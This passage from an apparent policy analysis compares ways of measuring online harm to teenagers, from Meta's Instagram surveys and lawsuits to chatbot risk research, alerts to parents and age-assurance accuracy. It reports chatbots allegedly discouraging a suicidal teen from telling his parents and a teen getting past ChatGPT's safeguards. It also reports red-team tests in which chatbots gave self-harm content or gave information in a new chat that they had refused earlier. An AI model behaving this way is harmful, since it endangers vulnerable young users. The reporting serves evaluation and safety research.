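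The youngest age group had the highest rate for eight of the 22 experiences. But only 67.5% of respondents reached the last question, which asked their age, and people who had recently had a bad experience on Instagram may have been more willing to answer the survey.

### Why both figures can be right

Bullying can affect a large percentage of people even if it makes up a tiny percentage of views. Suppose a 14-year-old looks at 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. If 5.5 of every 10,000 views are of bullying, he will see an average of 0.77 bullying posts a week. If those posts are spread evenly among users, his chance of seeing at least one in a week is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^1,400, or about 54%. In practice some teenagers see far more bullying than others, so the share who see any would be lower.

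The definition of harm matters too. A classmate's holiday photo breaks no rule but may make a girl feel worse about her body. Meta could enforce its rules perfectly without changing the 27.4% figure. The survey's designers added it because an existing Meta survey focused on experiences that broke the rules.

A count of views is also unlikely to find harm that happens in direct messages. Among people who reported an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, 68.6% said it had come that way.

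The survey also included a question about whether Instagram had ever been wrong to remove a post. Prevalence doesn't measure such mistakes, so a company that judged itself by prevalence alone could improve its figure by deleting harmless posts along with harmful ones.

Meta also used the survey to test its safety work, comparing ordinary users with a group that had not received its recent changes. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing violent images and less trouble posting, but more worry about their data. Meta's researchers reported no other significant differences, although they had chosen a sample large enough to detect a change of one percentage point. Meta could not have learned from a count of deleted posts how little most users had noticed the changes.

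Guardians who waited to be told about bad experiences would not have learned much. Users most often responded by blocking or muting the account. Only changing privacy settings was less common than talking to a parent or close friend.

### Meta's reply and the trials of 2026

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who worked on child safety at Meta, argued that the gap between the two measures showed the company's definitions were wrong. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), he and a former colleague said that managers who had built their careers on improving prevalence figures did not want to hear that the approach was failing. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and said the company acted on both. He also pointed out that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted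 advance.

Stone is right that the two measures are compatible, as the arithmetic shows. But Meta published the reassuring measure, while the survey became public largely through a leak and lawsuits.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and broken the state's consumer-protection law, as Lee reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. According to CBS News, the jurors worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose to the public, including the prevalence of content about teenage suicide.

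A larger case, brought by a coalition of states, went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Béjar told the jury that he had spent six years on child-safety tools but did not fully understand the threats to young users until his 14-year-old daughter joined Instagram and strangers began asking her for sex (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). He testified that young people "were experiencing harm at high rates" and not getting the support they needed. He also said Meta had focused on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its protections.

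Meta settled on 26 August for up to about $17 billion, before the jury could decide the case and before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. It did not admit wrongdoing. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer for Common Sense Media says the group would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when.

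The settlement makes teenagers' own reports more important. Meta must give them a better way to report harmful content and respond to 90% of those reports within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta also promises to check regularly how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, but doesn't say whether it will ask the teenagers or count the content.

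An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but an expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) expects the audit reports to be confidential. Parents may therefore still be unable to compare Meta's public claims with what its users say.

### When outsiders label the messages

In a later study, during the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked more than 1,000 teenagers whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then sampled the content those teenagers saw over three months. Those who felt bad about their bodies saw more content about body image and risky behaviour, according to PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*, which summarises a Reuters report. This doesn't show whether the posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers looked for such posts,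 but one question was enough to identify a group with noticeably different feeds.

A more direct test is to have the person involved and an outsider label the same message. Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021) did this for bullying in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, using 2,000 posts from an online peer-support platform. Software based on the posters' own view of their experience identified a significantly larger share of the bullying posts than software based on outsiders' labels. The outsiders' typical error was therefore to overlook bullying that the person involved recognised, especially when the post only hinted at it. The result may not apply fully to teenagers' private messages, because the posts came from people seeking support, not all of whom were minors.

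This matters for AI assistants because developers often train filters on examples that outsiders have labelled. Suppose teenagers find 100 conversations distressing, and the developer's annotators recognise only 60 as distressing. A filter that copied the annotators perfectly would miss the other 40, yet score 100% on any test that used the annotators' labels. Hiring more annotators who miss the same conversations wouldn't help, and the developer would discover the problem only by asking teenagers.

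Outsiders can also raise false alarms, for example by mistaking affectionate insults between friends for bullying. Teenagers' own labels can be wrong too, since a girl with an eating disorder might mark a crash diet as helpful. A developer could collect labels from both groups and have a specialist examine the disagreements, but asking minors to reread and share painful conversations also creates risks.

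### How parents and experts read the same conversations

Experts are outsiders too, and they don't necessarily notice the same things as parents. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, researchers showed both groups excerpts from real Character.AI conversations. They chose eight excerpts from 253 conversations that 11 people aged 13 to 21 had donated. After five trial interviews, the main study included eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, who typically read four excerpts each and discussed them for two to three hours.

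Parents tended to judge a conversation by its most alarming moment, and they often called the whole exchange high-risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious message. The experts paid more attention to whether something recurred, intensified or took up more and more of a young person's time.

If the girl asks once how to lose weight fast, her mother might want to know immediately. An expert might wait to see whether she also mentions skipping dinner, asks about fasting and stops talking about rowing. Waiting would produce fewer false alarms but might let a real problem grow for weeks. It also works only if the assistant can connect remarks from different days, which New York's memory rule could prevent.

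Parents wanted to be alerted in more situations than experts did. Experts generally wanted to reserve alerts for a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and to offer helplines or professional support in other cases. They feared that teenagers would stop confiding in an assistant that reported to their parents. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. One wanted a text "right now" if her child wrote anything suicidal, and another wanted to know about "even the most minor conversation".

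OpenAI's limited alerts are closer to what experts prefer, while the America First Policy Institute's keyword alerts are closer to what parents prefer. The researchers attribute the difference in preferences partly to the two groups' roles. Clinicians are trained to tell urgent cases from ordinary distress and to protect confidentiality, whereas parents feel directly responsible and have no such training. Parents can also act within minutes, so an early alert may be more useful to them than to a psychologist.

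The two groups' views partly overlapped. One expert thought any mention of suicide should lead to a report, as it would in counselling. Both groups preferred alerts that summarised what had happened and gave advice on how to raise it, rather than raw transcripts. Participants also disliked flat refusals, which they thought might make teenagers curious or send them elsewhere. One suggested letting a fictional character find a reason within the story to leave.

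Opinions on romance were also mixed. Twelve participants, seven of them experts, thought romantic roleplay with an AI could be acceptable if it suited the young person's age and stayed within limits. They compared it to fan fiction or teen romance novels. Six thought it unacceptable for anyone under 18. There was strong agreement that sexually explicit conversations were wrong for all minors. OpenAI's ban on any romantic language with minors is therefore stricter than many of these experts would have chosen.

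The experts also wanted a chatbot to notice hints. One said that if a teenager mentioned being hurt by other people, the chatbot should ask what had happened and give the teenager a chance to answer. By contrast, ChatGPT for Teens largely stopped asking questions in its replies to troubled users when it launched.

A sample of twenty-one people is too small to establish how parents or psychologists in general think. The researchers recruited them through an online service and classed anyone with a relevant degree or some work experience as an expert. They counted people who were both experts and parents only as experts. More importantly, the teenagers who had the conversations did not rate them, so the study can't show whether parents or experts came closer to the teenagers' own view. The study also doesn't report what happened to those teenagers afterwards.

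### Risks that rules leave out

In *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 344 chat logs from 11 young people, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153 reported incidents. They identified 84 specific risks and grouped them into six categories: mental wellbeing, behavioural and social development, toxicity, misuse and exploitation, bias and discrimination, and privacy.

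Some researchers argue that earlier lists of online risks fit chatbots badly. One widely used scheme for children sorts risks into content, contact, conduct and contract, but it was developed for services where people meet other people or see what they have posted. A chatbot writes new material in response to each message, so a teenager's mood can influence what she reads next.

OpenAI's higher-risk areas for teenagers cover only some of the six categories and correspond most closely to mental wellbeing. The teen list omits bias, privacy and the misuse of AI against classmates, though OpenAI's rules for users of all ages address some of these. Yu, Liu and colleagues mention a pupil who used AI to make nude images of nearly 50 girls at his school. Rules about how an assistant treats its own user would do little to protect those girls.

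Behavioural and social development is the hardest category to turn into a rule. It includes losing social skills, withdrawing from friends and having harmful habits gradually reinforced. Even if OpenAI forbids its assistant to tell a girl that it is her best friend, she may become lonelier if she talks to it every evening instead of making up with her real best friend. A filter that checks replies one at a time would find nothing wrong, just as Meta's prevalence figure did not include the holiday photo.

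Public complaints are an incomplete guide to these risks. The researchers found chatbots exploiting young people's developmental vulnerabilities only in the chat logs, not in the Reddit posts or incident reports. A legislature that relies on lawsuits and parents' accounts may also miss this. But the logs came from 11 people, some of them adults, and three researchers decided what counted as a risk. The list of 84 risks shows the variety of possible harms but doesn't measure how common each one is.

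### From Instagram to assistants

Instagram's figures do not show how often an assistant harms a teenager. On ordinary ChatGPT, strangers can't send her sexual messages and classmates can't bully her. None of the survey's 22 experiences closely matches an assistant's own failures, such as giving bad dieting advice or encouraging her to keep talking. The interviews are more relevant because they used real AI conversations, but those came from Character.AI, where users mostly talk to invented characters. An expert who accepts flirting in an obvious story might object to it from an assistant that also helps with chemistry.

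The difference between counting replies and counting people does apply to assistants. If an assistant broke its rules in one out of 1,000 replies, a teenager who received 50 replies a week would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one bad reply that week. Among a million such teenagers, about 49,000 would get one each week. OpenAI's published scores aren't enough to calculate the real number.

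The nearest equivalent to Meta's survey is Common Sense Media's question to young chatbot users about replies that weren't OK. That survey could not match their answers to the conversations, but a developer could do so with the teenagers' permission. It could ask a random sample of them about the past week and compare their answers with its filters' decisions. It could also temporarily withhold a new safeguard from some users to see whether it made any difference. Withholding a safeguard against suicide would be hard to defend, but withholding break reminders or a change in tone would carry little risk. The developer's survey should also ask about unhelpful refusals, which OpenAI's under-18 scores leave out.

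## Whose judgment matches actual harm?

Teenagers report bad experiences that Meta's published figures leave out, and parents want more alerts than experts do. These disagreements don't show who is right. If the 15-year-old's mother thinks her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT are dangerous and the daughter thinks they are harmless, both could be wrong, because the conversations might be doing her good. To find out, someone has to look at what happens to teenagers afterwards.

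### How to check a risk judgment

An ideal study would record people's predictions before anyone knew the outcome. Suppose 100 girls ask an assistant how to lose weight fast, and 10 of them develop an eating disorder within a year. Each mother had put her daughter's chance at 60%, and each girl had put her own at 5%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between forecast and result, with illness counted as 1 and no illness as 0. Lower scores are better. The mothers would score 0.34 and the girls about 0.09.

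The girls would be more accurate overall, but the 10 who became ill would have been badly wrong about themselves. A doctor who could identify those 10 in advance would be more accurate than both groups. Even so, the doctor's forecasts wouldn't show whether alerting the mother would have helped, because that depends on what she would have done next.

Research on chatbots hasn't yet tested whose risk judgments match actual harm. It consists mostly of accounts of individual deaths, studies that follow users over time, and tests of how chatbots reply to invented teenagers.

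### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his death resulted from extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The two sides settled after the judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused his death.

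Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged their 16-year-old son from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT and had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote. An assistant can recommend help 100 times and still, in one reply, persuade a boy not to talk to his mother. It is much harder to establish whether that reply changed what he did, and doing so requires more evidence than the chat log.

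Deaths like these can show that a harm is possible, but not how common it is. Suppose 10 million teenagers use chatbots and 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 500 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have mentioned suicide to a chatbot. The cases are still a good reason to fix the failures they reveal, since a company doesn't need to know how often its assistant discourages a suicidal boy from seeking help before trying to prevent this.

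*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the private suits in California have been combined in one coordinated proceeding. In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit, over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight states that sued that month mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. A court could uphold that accusation without deciding how many teenagers ChatGPT has harmed.

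### Does using a chatbot make teenagers worse off?

Nobody has followed young chatbot users to see whether the conversations affect their risk of suicide or their chances of getting treatment, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, August 2026), a review by staff of Crisis Text Line, a US text-message support service. Research on loneliness, dependence and general well-being is further along, but most of the participants are adults.

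The most relevant study followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, whose average age was 13. According to a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, those who were anxious or depressed at the start were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The unhappy teenagers were using AI partly to escape their feelings and find company. This is evidence against the simple account in which chatbots make contented teenagers miserable. However, the study came out in 2024, before today's assistants, and an average could hide a few teenagers who got much worse.

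Much of the other research on adolescents measures AI use and mental health at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. Nagata and colleagues, for example, report links between AI use and depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being at the end. It had a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did had lower well-being. This indirect effect was about 0.03 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on a well-being scale where most people score between 40 and 60.

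Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots reduce well-being by taking time away from other people. At the end of the study, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so having fewer friends nearby may also have led people to talk to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the follow-up survey, and the study wasn't designed to isolate effects on teenagers.

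The apparent direction of cause can depend on how researchers measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later when the study measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, the clear result was that people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more.

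A randomised experiment should avoid this problem. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to chatbot conversations that varied in whether they typed or spoke and whether they discussed personal matters. After four weeks, none of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, dependence or problematic use. Participants who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how much to use it. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen without one. It also lasted only a month and did not include minors.

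Chatbots can also help. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 review that pooled earlier studies of adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress overall. Those that chose their replies from a prepared set were the most reliable, while those that write new replies, as ChatGPT does, had more variable results.

The same support may have good and bad effects at once. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely in one part of the study. They also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The study was short and relied on students' own reports, so these links may not be causal.

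### Who prefers a warm chatbot?

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared how parents and children reacted to the same conversations, which few studies have done. They showed 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a conversation about being ignored in a group project. In the warm version, the chatbot said it cared and promised to be there "no matter what happens". In the plain version, it was kind but mentioned that AI has no feelings. The table leaves out people who were unsure or wanted neither.

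| Preferred version | Children | Parents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | 67% | 53% |
| Plain | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

The children trusted the warm chatbot more and felt closer to it, but did not find it significantly more helpful. Those who preferred it tended to be more vulnerable. Their anxiety scores averaged 51, compared with 45 for those who preferred the plain version, on a scale where 50 is typical for their age. Their parents also rated family relationships as poorer.

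Parents who favour the plain version could argue that warmth attracts the children most likely to become dependent, and their children could reply that anxious people need warmth most. The experiment can't show who is right, because the children only read two short transcripts and nobody checked how they were doing later. It does suggest that a developer could remove the phrases OpenAI now forbids, such as claims to have feelings, without making the advice much less useful. More than half the parents chose the warm version too, so a rule against it would not simply put parents' wishes into practice.

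### Tests with invented teenagers

Researchers can quickly learn how an assistant behaves by posing as teenagers. These tests show whether its replies meet a standard, but not whether the standard protects teenagers.

Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, and the chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. In another study, 30% of the chatbots tested supported a fictional girl's veiled wish to die. Teenagers often reveal suicidal thoughts indirectly or over many messages, and chatbots still often miss these signs. Companion chatbots tend to do worse than general assistants.

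Common Sense Media, whose Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens, has also tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Its report, *Claude*, covers Opus 4.6 and other models that Anthropic has since replaced. When testers showed signs of a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and kept offering them when testers objected. But this caution often disappeared in a new chat, where Claude gave detailed information about harmful substances that it had just refused to give. It also kept talking to users who were very probably teenagers, although Anthropic doesn't allow them to use it.

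The failures in new chats count against New York's memory rule, which could make them harder to fix for minors.

Clinicians' ratings can identify replies that sound kind but are mistaken. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots judging possible replies to suicidal people rated warm replies too highly, even ones that specialists in suicide considered inappropriate. A developer that used an AI model to grade its assistant might therefore reward a comforting tone over sound advice. Teenagers might also overrate warm replies, but the researchers didn't ask them.

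If experts write the standard and then grade the replies, the test can't show that the experts are right. Common Sense Media criticised Claude for asking so many follow-up questions in mental health conversations, because the organisation wanted Claude to hand users over to a person quickly. But some of the psychology experts who read Character.AI conversations wanted a chatbot to ask what had happened. Each view sounds reasonable, and an assistant that satisfied one group could fail the other's test.

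Even the most common standard, whether a reply includes a helpline, has little evidence behind it. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. Crisis Text Line is one of those services, so its staff had little obvious reason to play down the value of referrals. In one set of interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, nobody reported calling a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. A fall in helpline referrals, like the one after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, is therefore worrying but doesn't prove that teenagers became less safe.

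### Does monitoring by guardians help?

If guardians see the risks correctly, giving them more information should make minors safer. Research from before chatbots gives some reason to doubt this.

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. Children got into less trouble when their parents knew more about their lives. But the parents knew most of this because their children had volunteered it, not because they had asked questions or set rules. The research may therefore be a reason to avoid surveillance, since a teenager who expects to be watched may tell parents less.

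A later Dutch study by Hawk and colleagues (2013) similarly found that when children felt their parents invaded their privacy, the parents later knew less about their children's lives, apparently because the children became more secretive. For *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) surveyed 215 American parents and their teenagers about phone monitoring apps. Teenagers whose parents used the apps reported more online risks, including harassment and unwanted sexual messages.

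That last result doesn't mean the apps caused the harassment, since a father who discovers that strangers are messaging his daughter has a good reason to install one. These studies also can't show what a rare alert about suicide would do, because such an alert reveals much less to a parent than reading every message does. The studies therefore count against the America First Policy Institute's keyword alerts more than against OpenAI's limited ones.

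The mother who has noticed skipped dinners could ask her daughter about them without any alert. If an alert told her about the weight-loss question and she began by demanding to see the phone, her daughter, who is her best source of information, might stop talking to her. A developer could test which approach works better by offering a random half of interested families help with linking their accounts, then asking parents and teenagers in both groups a few months later how the teenager was doing and how much they talked to each other.

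### When Character.AI shut out under-18s

Character.AI went much further than monitoring. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, lowering the limit as the date approached. The company promised them other creative features, such as making videos and stories with the characters, Fortune reported.

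*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots, identified 53 topics, including emotional support, dependence, and damage to social and academic life. Character.AI's ban took away support that teenagers valued, along with the dependence. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was concerned enough about the sudden loss to ask the state's health department to warn parents, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company said it had given teenagers time to adjust and lists of other forums and mental health resources.

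*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that Halpern's concern was reasonable. The researchers identified 30 occasions when companies closed or changed chatbots that people used for company, including Character.AI's ban. For 19 of these events, they used software to detect language associated with distress in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time.

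After an average event, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10%, and the odds of suicidal language by about 12%. If 2% of posts contained suicidal language before the event, a 12% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The plausible range for suicidal language included no increase. The rise in suicidal language was larger when users lost something central to the relationship, and the rise in lonely language was larger when the company gave them no help with the change.

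These figures probably overstate the distress that a typical change causes, because the researchers mostly chose events that had already provoked complaints. Software can also mistake angry posts for despairing ones. The study doesn't give a separate result for Character.AI's ban. It also covers only the first two weeks after each event, so it would count a teenager who grieved at first as harmed even if she later saw more of her friends.

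The ban may also have missed many of the teenagers it targeted, because those who lied about their age could keep chatting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that the platform's weak age checks made it easy to sign up with a false age.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence about whether the ban was good for teenagers. A sale could bring another abrupt change for the people who still use its chatbots.

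### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia has tried a similar restriction on a national scale. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Parents can't allow an exception. Companies that break the law face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents can't be fined. The services covered include Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not standalone assistants such as ChatGPT.

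In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That count doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have had accounts on several platforms, some will have opened new ones with a false age, and children can watch many YouTube videos without an account. It also doesn't show whether children are sleeping better or being bullied less.

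A better test would compare 15-year-olds, who lost their accounts, with 16-year-olds, who kept them, before and after the law took effect. If only the younger group became happier, the law would be a likely reason. This comparison might still underestimate the effect, since a 16-year-old whose younger friends have left Instagram may also use it less.

Critics of the law feared that it would isolate teenagers who depend on the internet for support, such as a gay boy in a small town. Average outcomes could improve even if he were seriously harmed. The law also overrides parents who think their own 15-year-old is ready, so good results would be evidence that legislatures judge the risks of social media better than parents do. They would be weaker evidence about AI assistants, because a teenager can give up a chatbot without classmates having to leave at the same time.

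### Whose judgment does the evidence favour?

There is little disagreement about sexually explicit conversations, which parents, experts and state laws all oppose for minors. None of the studies that followed chatbot users measured the effects of such conversations, so the case for banning them depends on a shared view of how anyone should treat a child. That view is a good enough reason for a ban, but it doesn't settle whether a 17-year-old may write a love story with an invented character. Experts disagree about this, and the outcome research doesn't support one position over another.

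For dependence, the evidence modestly supports the experts who look for patterns and ask why a teenager is using a chatbot. Nagata and colleagues report that poorer mental health is associated mainly with using AI to meet emotional needs, while using it to learn is usually unrelated to mental health or associated with better mental health. California's limit of two hours a day treats both uses alike, and a parent who counts hours may make the same mistake. The evidence also gives some support to teenagers' judgment, since dependence was the risk they mentioned most on Reddit. But the measured effects are small and uncertain, and distress seems to lead to dependence at least as much as the reverse, so taking the chatbot away may not relieve the original distress.

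Specialists have the best claim to judge self-harm risk accurately. They recognise inappropriate replies that sound caring, and tests based on their standards have exposed failures that developers needed to fix. These results are a strong reason not to rely on a developer's judgment alone, but they don't settle when to send alerts. Specialists would reserve alerts for emergencies and parents want them earlier, and nobody has measured whether either policy prevents harm. Zuromski and colleagues note that researchers also haven't worked out how to identify the families in which telling a parent would be dangerous.

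Dieting has the weakest evidence of the four. Nagata and colleagues mention a link between AI use and the risk of eating disorders, but that can't show whether a chatbot's advice made anyone ill. OpenAI's scores measure how well its models follow its own rules. No study has followed girls who asked an assistant how to lose weight and recorded which became ill. The mother has noticed skipped dinners and the daughter knows about Saturday's weigh-in, but the research gives no reason to prefer either one's estimate of the danger.

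## Can an assistant tell who is a minor?

An assistant can apply rules for minors only to users it classifies as minors, whoever writes those rules. Methods of establishing age, known as age assurance, range from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods by how well they work, their side effects and whether people accept them. In general, the most reliable methods need documents that some people lack, and the most convenient ones make more mistakes.

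### Birth dates and documents

Asking users for their birth date requires almost no data and excludes hardly anyone, but it is accurate only if they answer honestly. An answer under 18 is usually believable, because few adults want a more restricted service, but an answer over 18 is much weaker evidence. ChatGPT nevertheless starts from the stated age. When testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute created accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, ChatGPT never asked for proof of age.

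In a document check, the service or a firm it hires reads the birth date on a passport, driving licence or ID card, and often compares the photo with a live selfie. A bank, mobile phone company or government agency that already knows the user's age can instead confirm it. Lueks and colleagues rate both methods as highly reliable because the result is as accurate as the official record it is based on, but they give no error rate.

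Document checks wrongly exclude adults who have no suitable papers. Many teenagers have none either. Germany, for example, requires people to have an ID only from the age of 16. Teenagers' lack of papers would matter a great deal if a 13-year-old had to prove that she wasn't 12, but it matters less for an assistant that treats everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise, because minors wouldn't have to show anything.

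People are also more likely to support document checks than to agree to one themselves. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2025 British poll in which large majorities supported age checks, but only 37% of people said they would prove their own age to use social media.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs a selfie instead of a document. Software compares the face with patterns learned from many photos and estimates an age. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true ages. If the software guesses 17 for a 15-year-old and 14 for a 16-year-old, its mean absolute error is two years.

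The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of age-estimation software, open to any developer. In a 2014 NIST study, the best software had an average error of 4.3 years. In May 2024, errors for people aged 13 to 16 ranged from about 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. By that October, the lowest error had fallen to 1.88 years, according to its article *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. ROC (2026), which sells such software, says the version it submitted in February 2026 has the lowest error in NIST's child-safety test, so the record is presumably now below 1.88 years.

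An average error of under two years is still large for separating teenagers from children. The leading software in October 2024 placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group, and it wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds there.

Australia funded a broader trial before it introduced its minimum age for social media. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025), the part on faces, reports 28,514 tests, most of them on school students. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but the combined results were worse. The table shows the share of people the systems accepted as old enough.

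| True age | Accepted as 13 or over | Accepted as 16 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

A social network that relied on these systems to admit only people aged 16 or over would have let in nearly three quarters of 15-year-olds and shut out one in seven 16-year-olds. These figures somewhat overstate the systems' accuracy, because the testers excluded two suppliers from the 16-and-over results for consistently poor performance.

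The trial's main report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025), nevertheless concludes that age assurance can work "privately, efficiently and effectively". This conclusion is more convincing for telling 12-year-olds from 40-year-olds than for enforcing a limit of 16. The chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, resigned from the advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about how the trial had presented its preliminary findings.

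The Australian testers also found that facial estimation was less accurate for older adults, for people who are not white, and for women and girls near an age limit. Indigenous Australians were underrepresented in the photos that suppliers used to train their software. People with darker skin were more likely to be wrongly accepted as old enough, so a dark-skinned 16-year-old may be more likely than a light-skinned classmate to lose protections meant for both.

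### Why estimators need a buffer

Age estimates are least reliable close to the age limit, so a service that wants to admit only adults cannot safely accept everyone the software estimates to be at least 18. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve centered on a person's true age and are off by two years on average. A girl of seventeen and a half would have about a 42% chance of being estimated at 18 or older. If the service required an estimate of at least 21, her chance of getting in would fall to about 8%.

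The three-year buffer between the legal age and the required estimate makes young adults more likely to be rejected. A student aged nineteen and a half would have a 73% chance of passing if the required estimate were 18, but only a 27% chance if it were 21. The Australian trial therefore describes a service that accepts people who look 21 or over, rejects those who look under 15, and asks everyone in between for other evidence. It found that mistakes became rare about two to three years from an age limit.

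Even a wide buffer can fail if the software is inaccurate. NIST also runs a test called "Challenge 25", named after the practice of asking customers who look under 25 for ID. In the first round, the software wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of people in one set of photos, depending on the developer.

### Signals from devices, guardians and reusable credentials

A phone's operating system or app store can establish a user's age once and then pass an age bracket to every app. This saves the user from repeating the check and can keep a selfie or document on the phone. The signal is only as accurate as the birth date, face scan or document behind it. An assistant also can't tell whether the signal describes the person typing. On a family tablet, it might give the father's age bracket while his daughter asks about dieting.

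Apple is experimenting with age checks in its operating system, and California will require operating systems to collect users' ages. Lueks and colleagues warn that strict requirements could harm smaller, open-source operating systems, whose users might lose access to services through no fault of their own.

A guardian can also enter a minor's age when setting up the phone, so no software has to guess it. Lueks and colleagues consider this highly reliable when guardians set up parental controls correctly, but many don't, some by choice. In one survey they cite, 60% of parents who didn't use controls said they trusted their children to make good decisions.

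A guardian's confirmation is harder to use outside the home. A website would have to verify that the adult is the child's guardian, and in many countries official documents rarely record that relationship. Guardians may also block useful services, such as support for gay or transgender teenagers whose families disapprove of them.

**Reusable credentials** separate the age check from the service that needs the answer. The 40-year-old maths tutor could ask his bank to confirm his age once. The bank would issue a digital credential, which his phone would store, and the phone could then prove to ChatGPT that he is over 18 without giving his name or birth date. A well-designed credential has three properties:

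- It reveals only the fact that the service needs, such as an age band.
- The bank can't find out where he uses it.
- The services he visits can't use it to recognise him or build a profile of him.

The strongest versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing anything else. The European Union's planned digital identity system requires all three properties. A simpler design gives people a batch of single-use tokens, but the issuer can trace where someone uses them.

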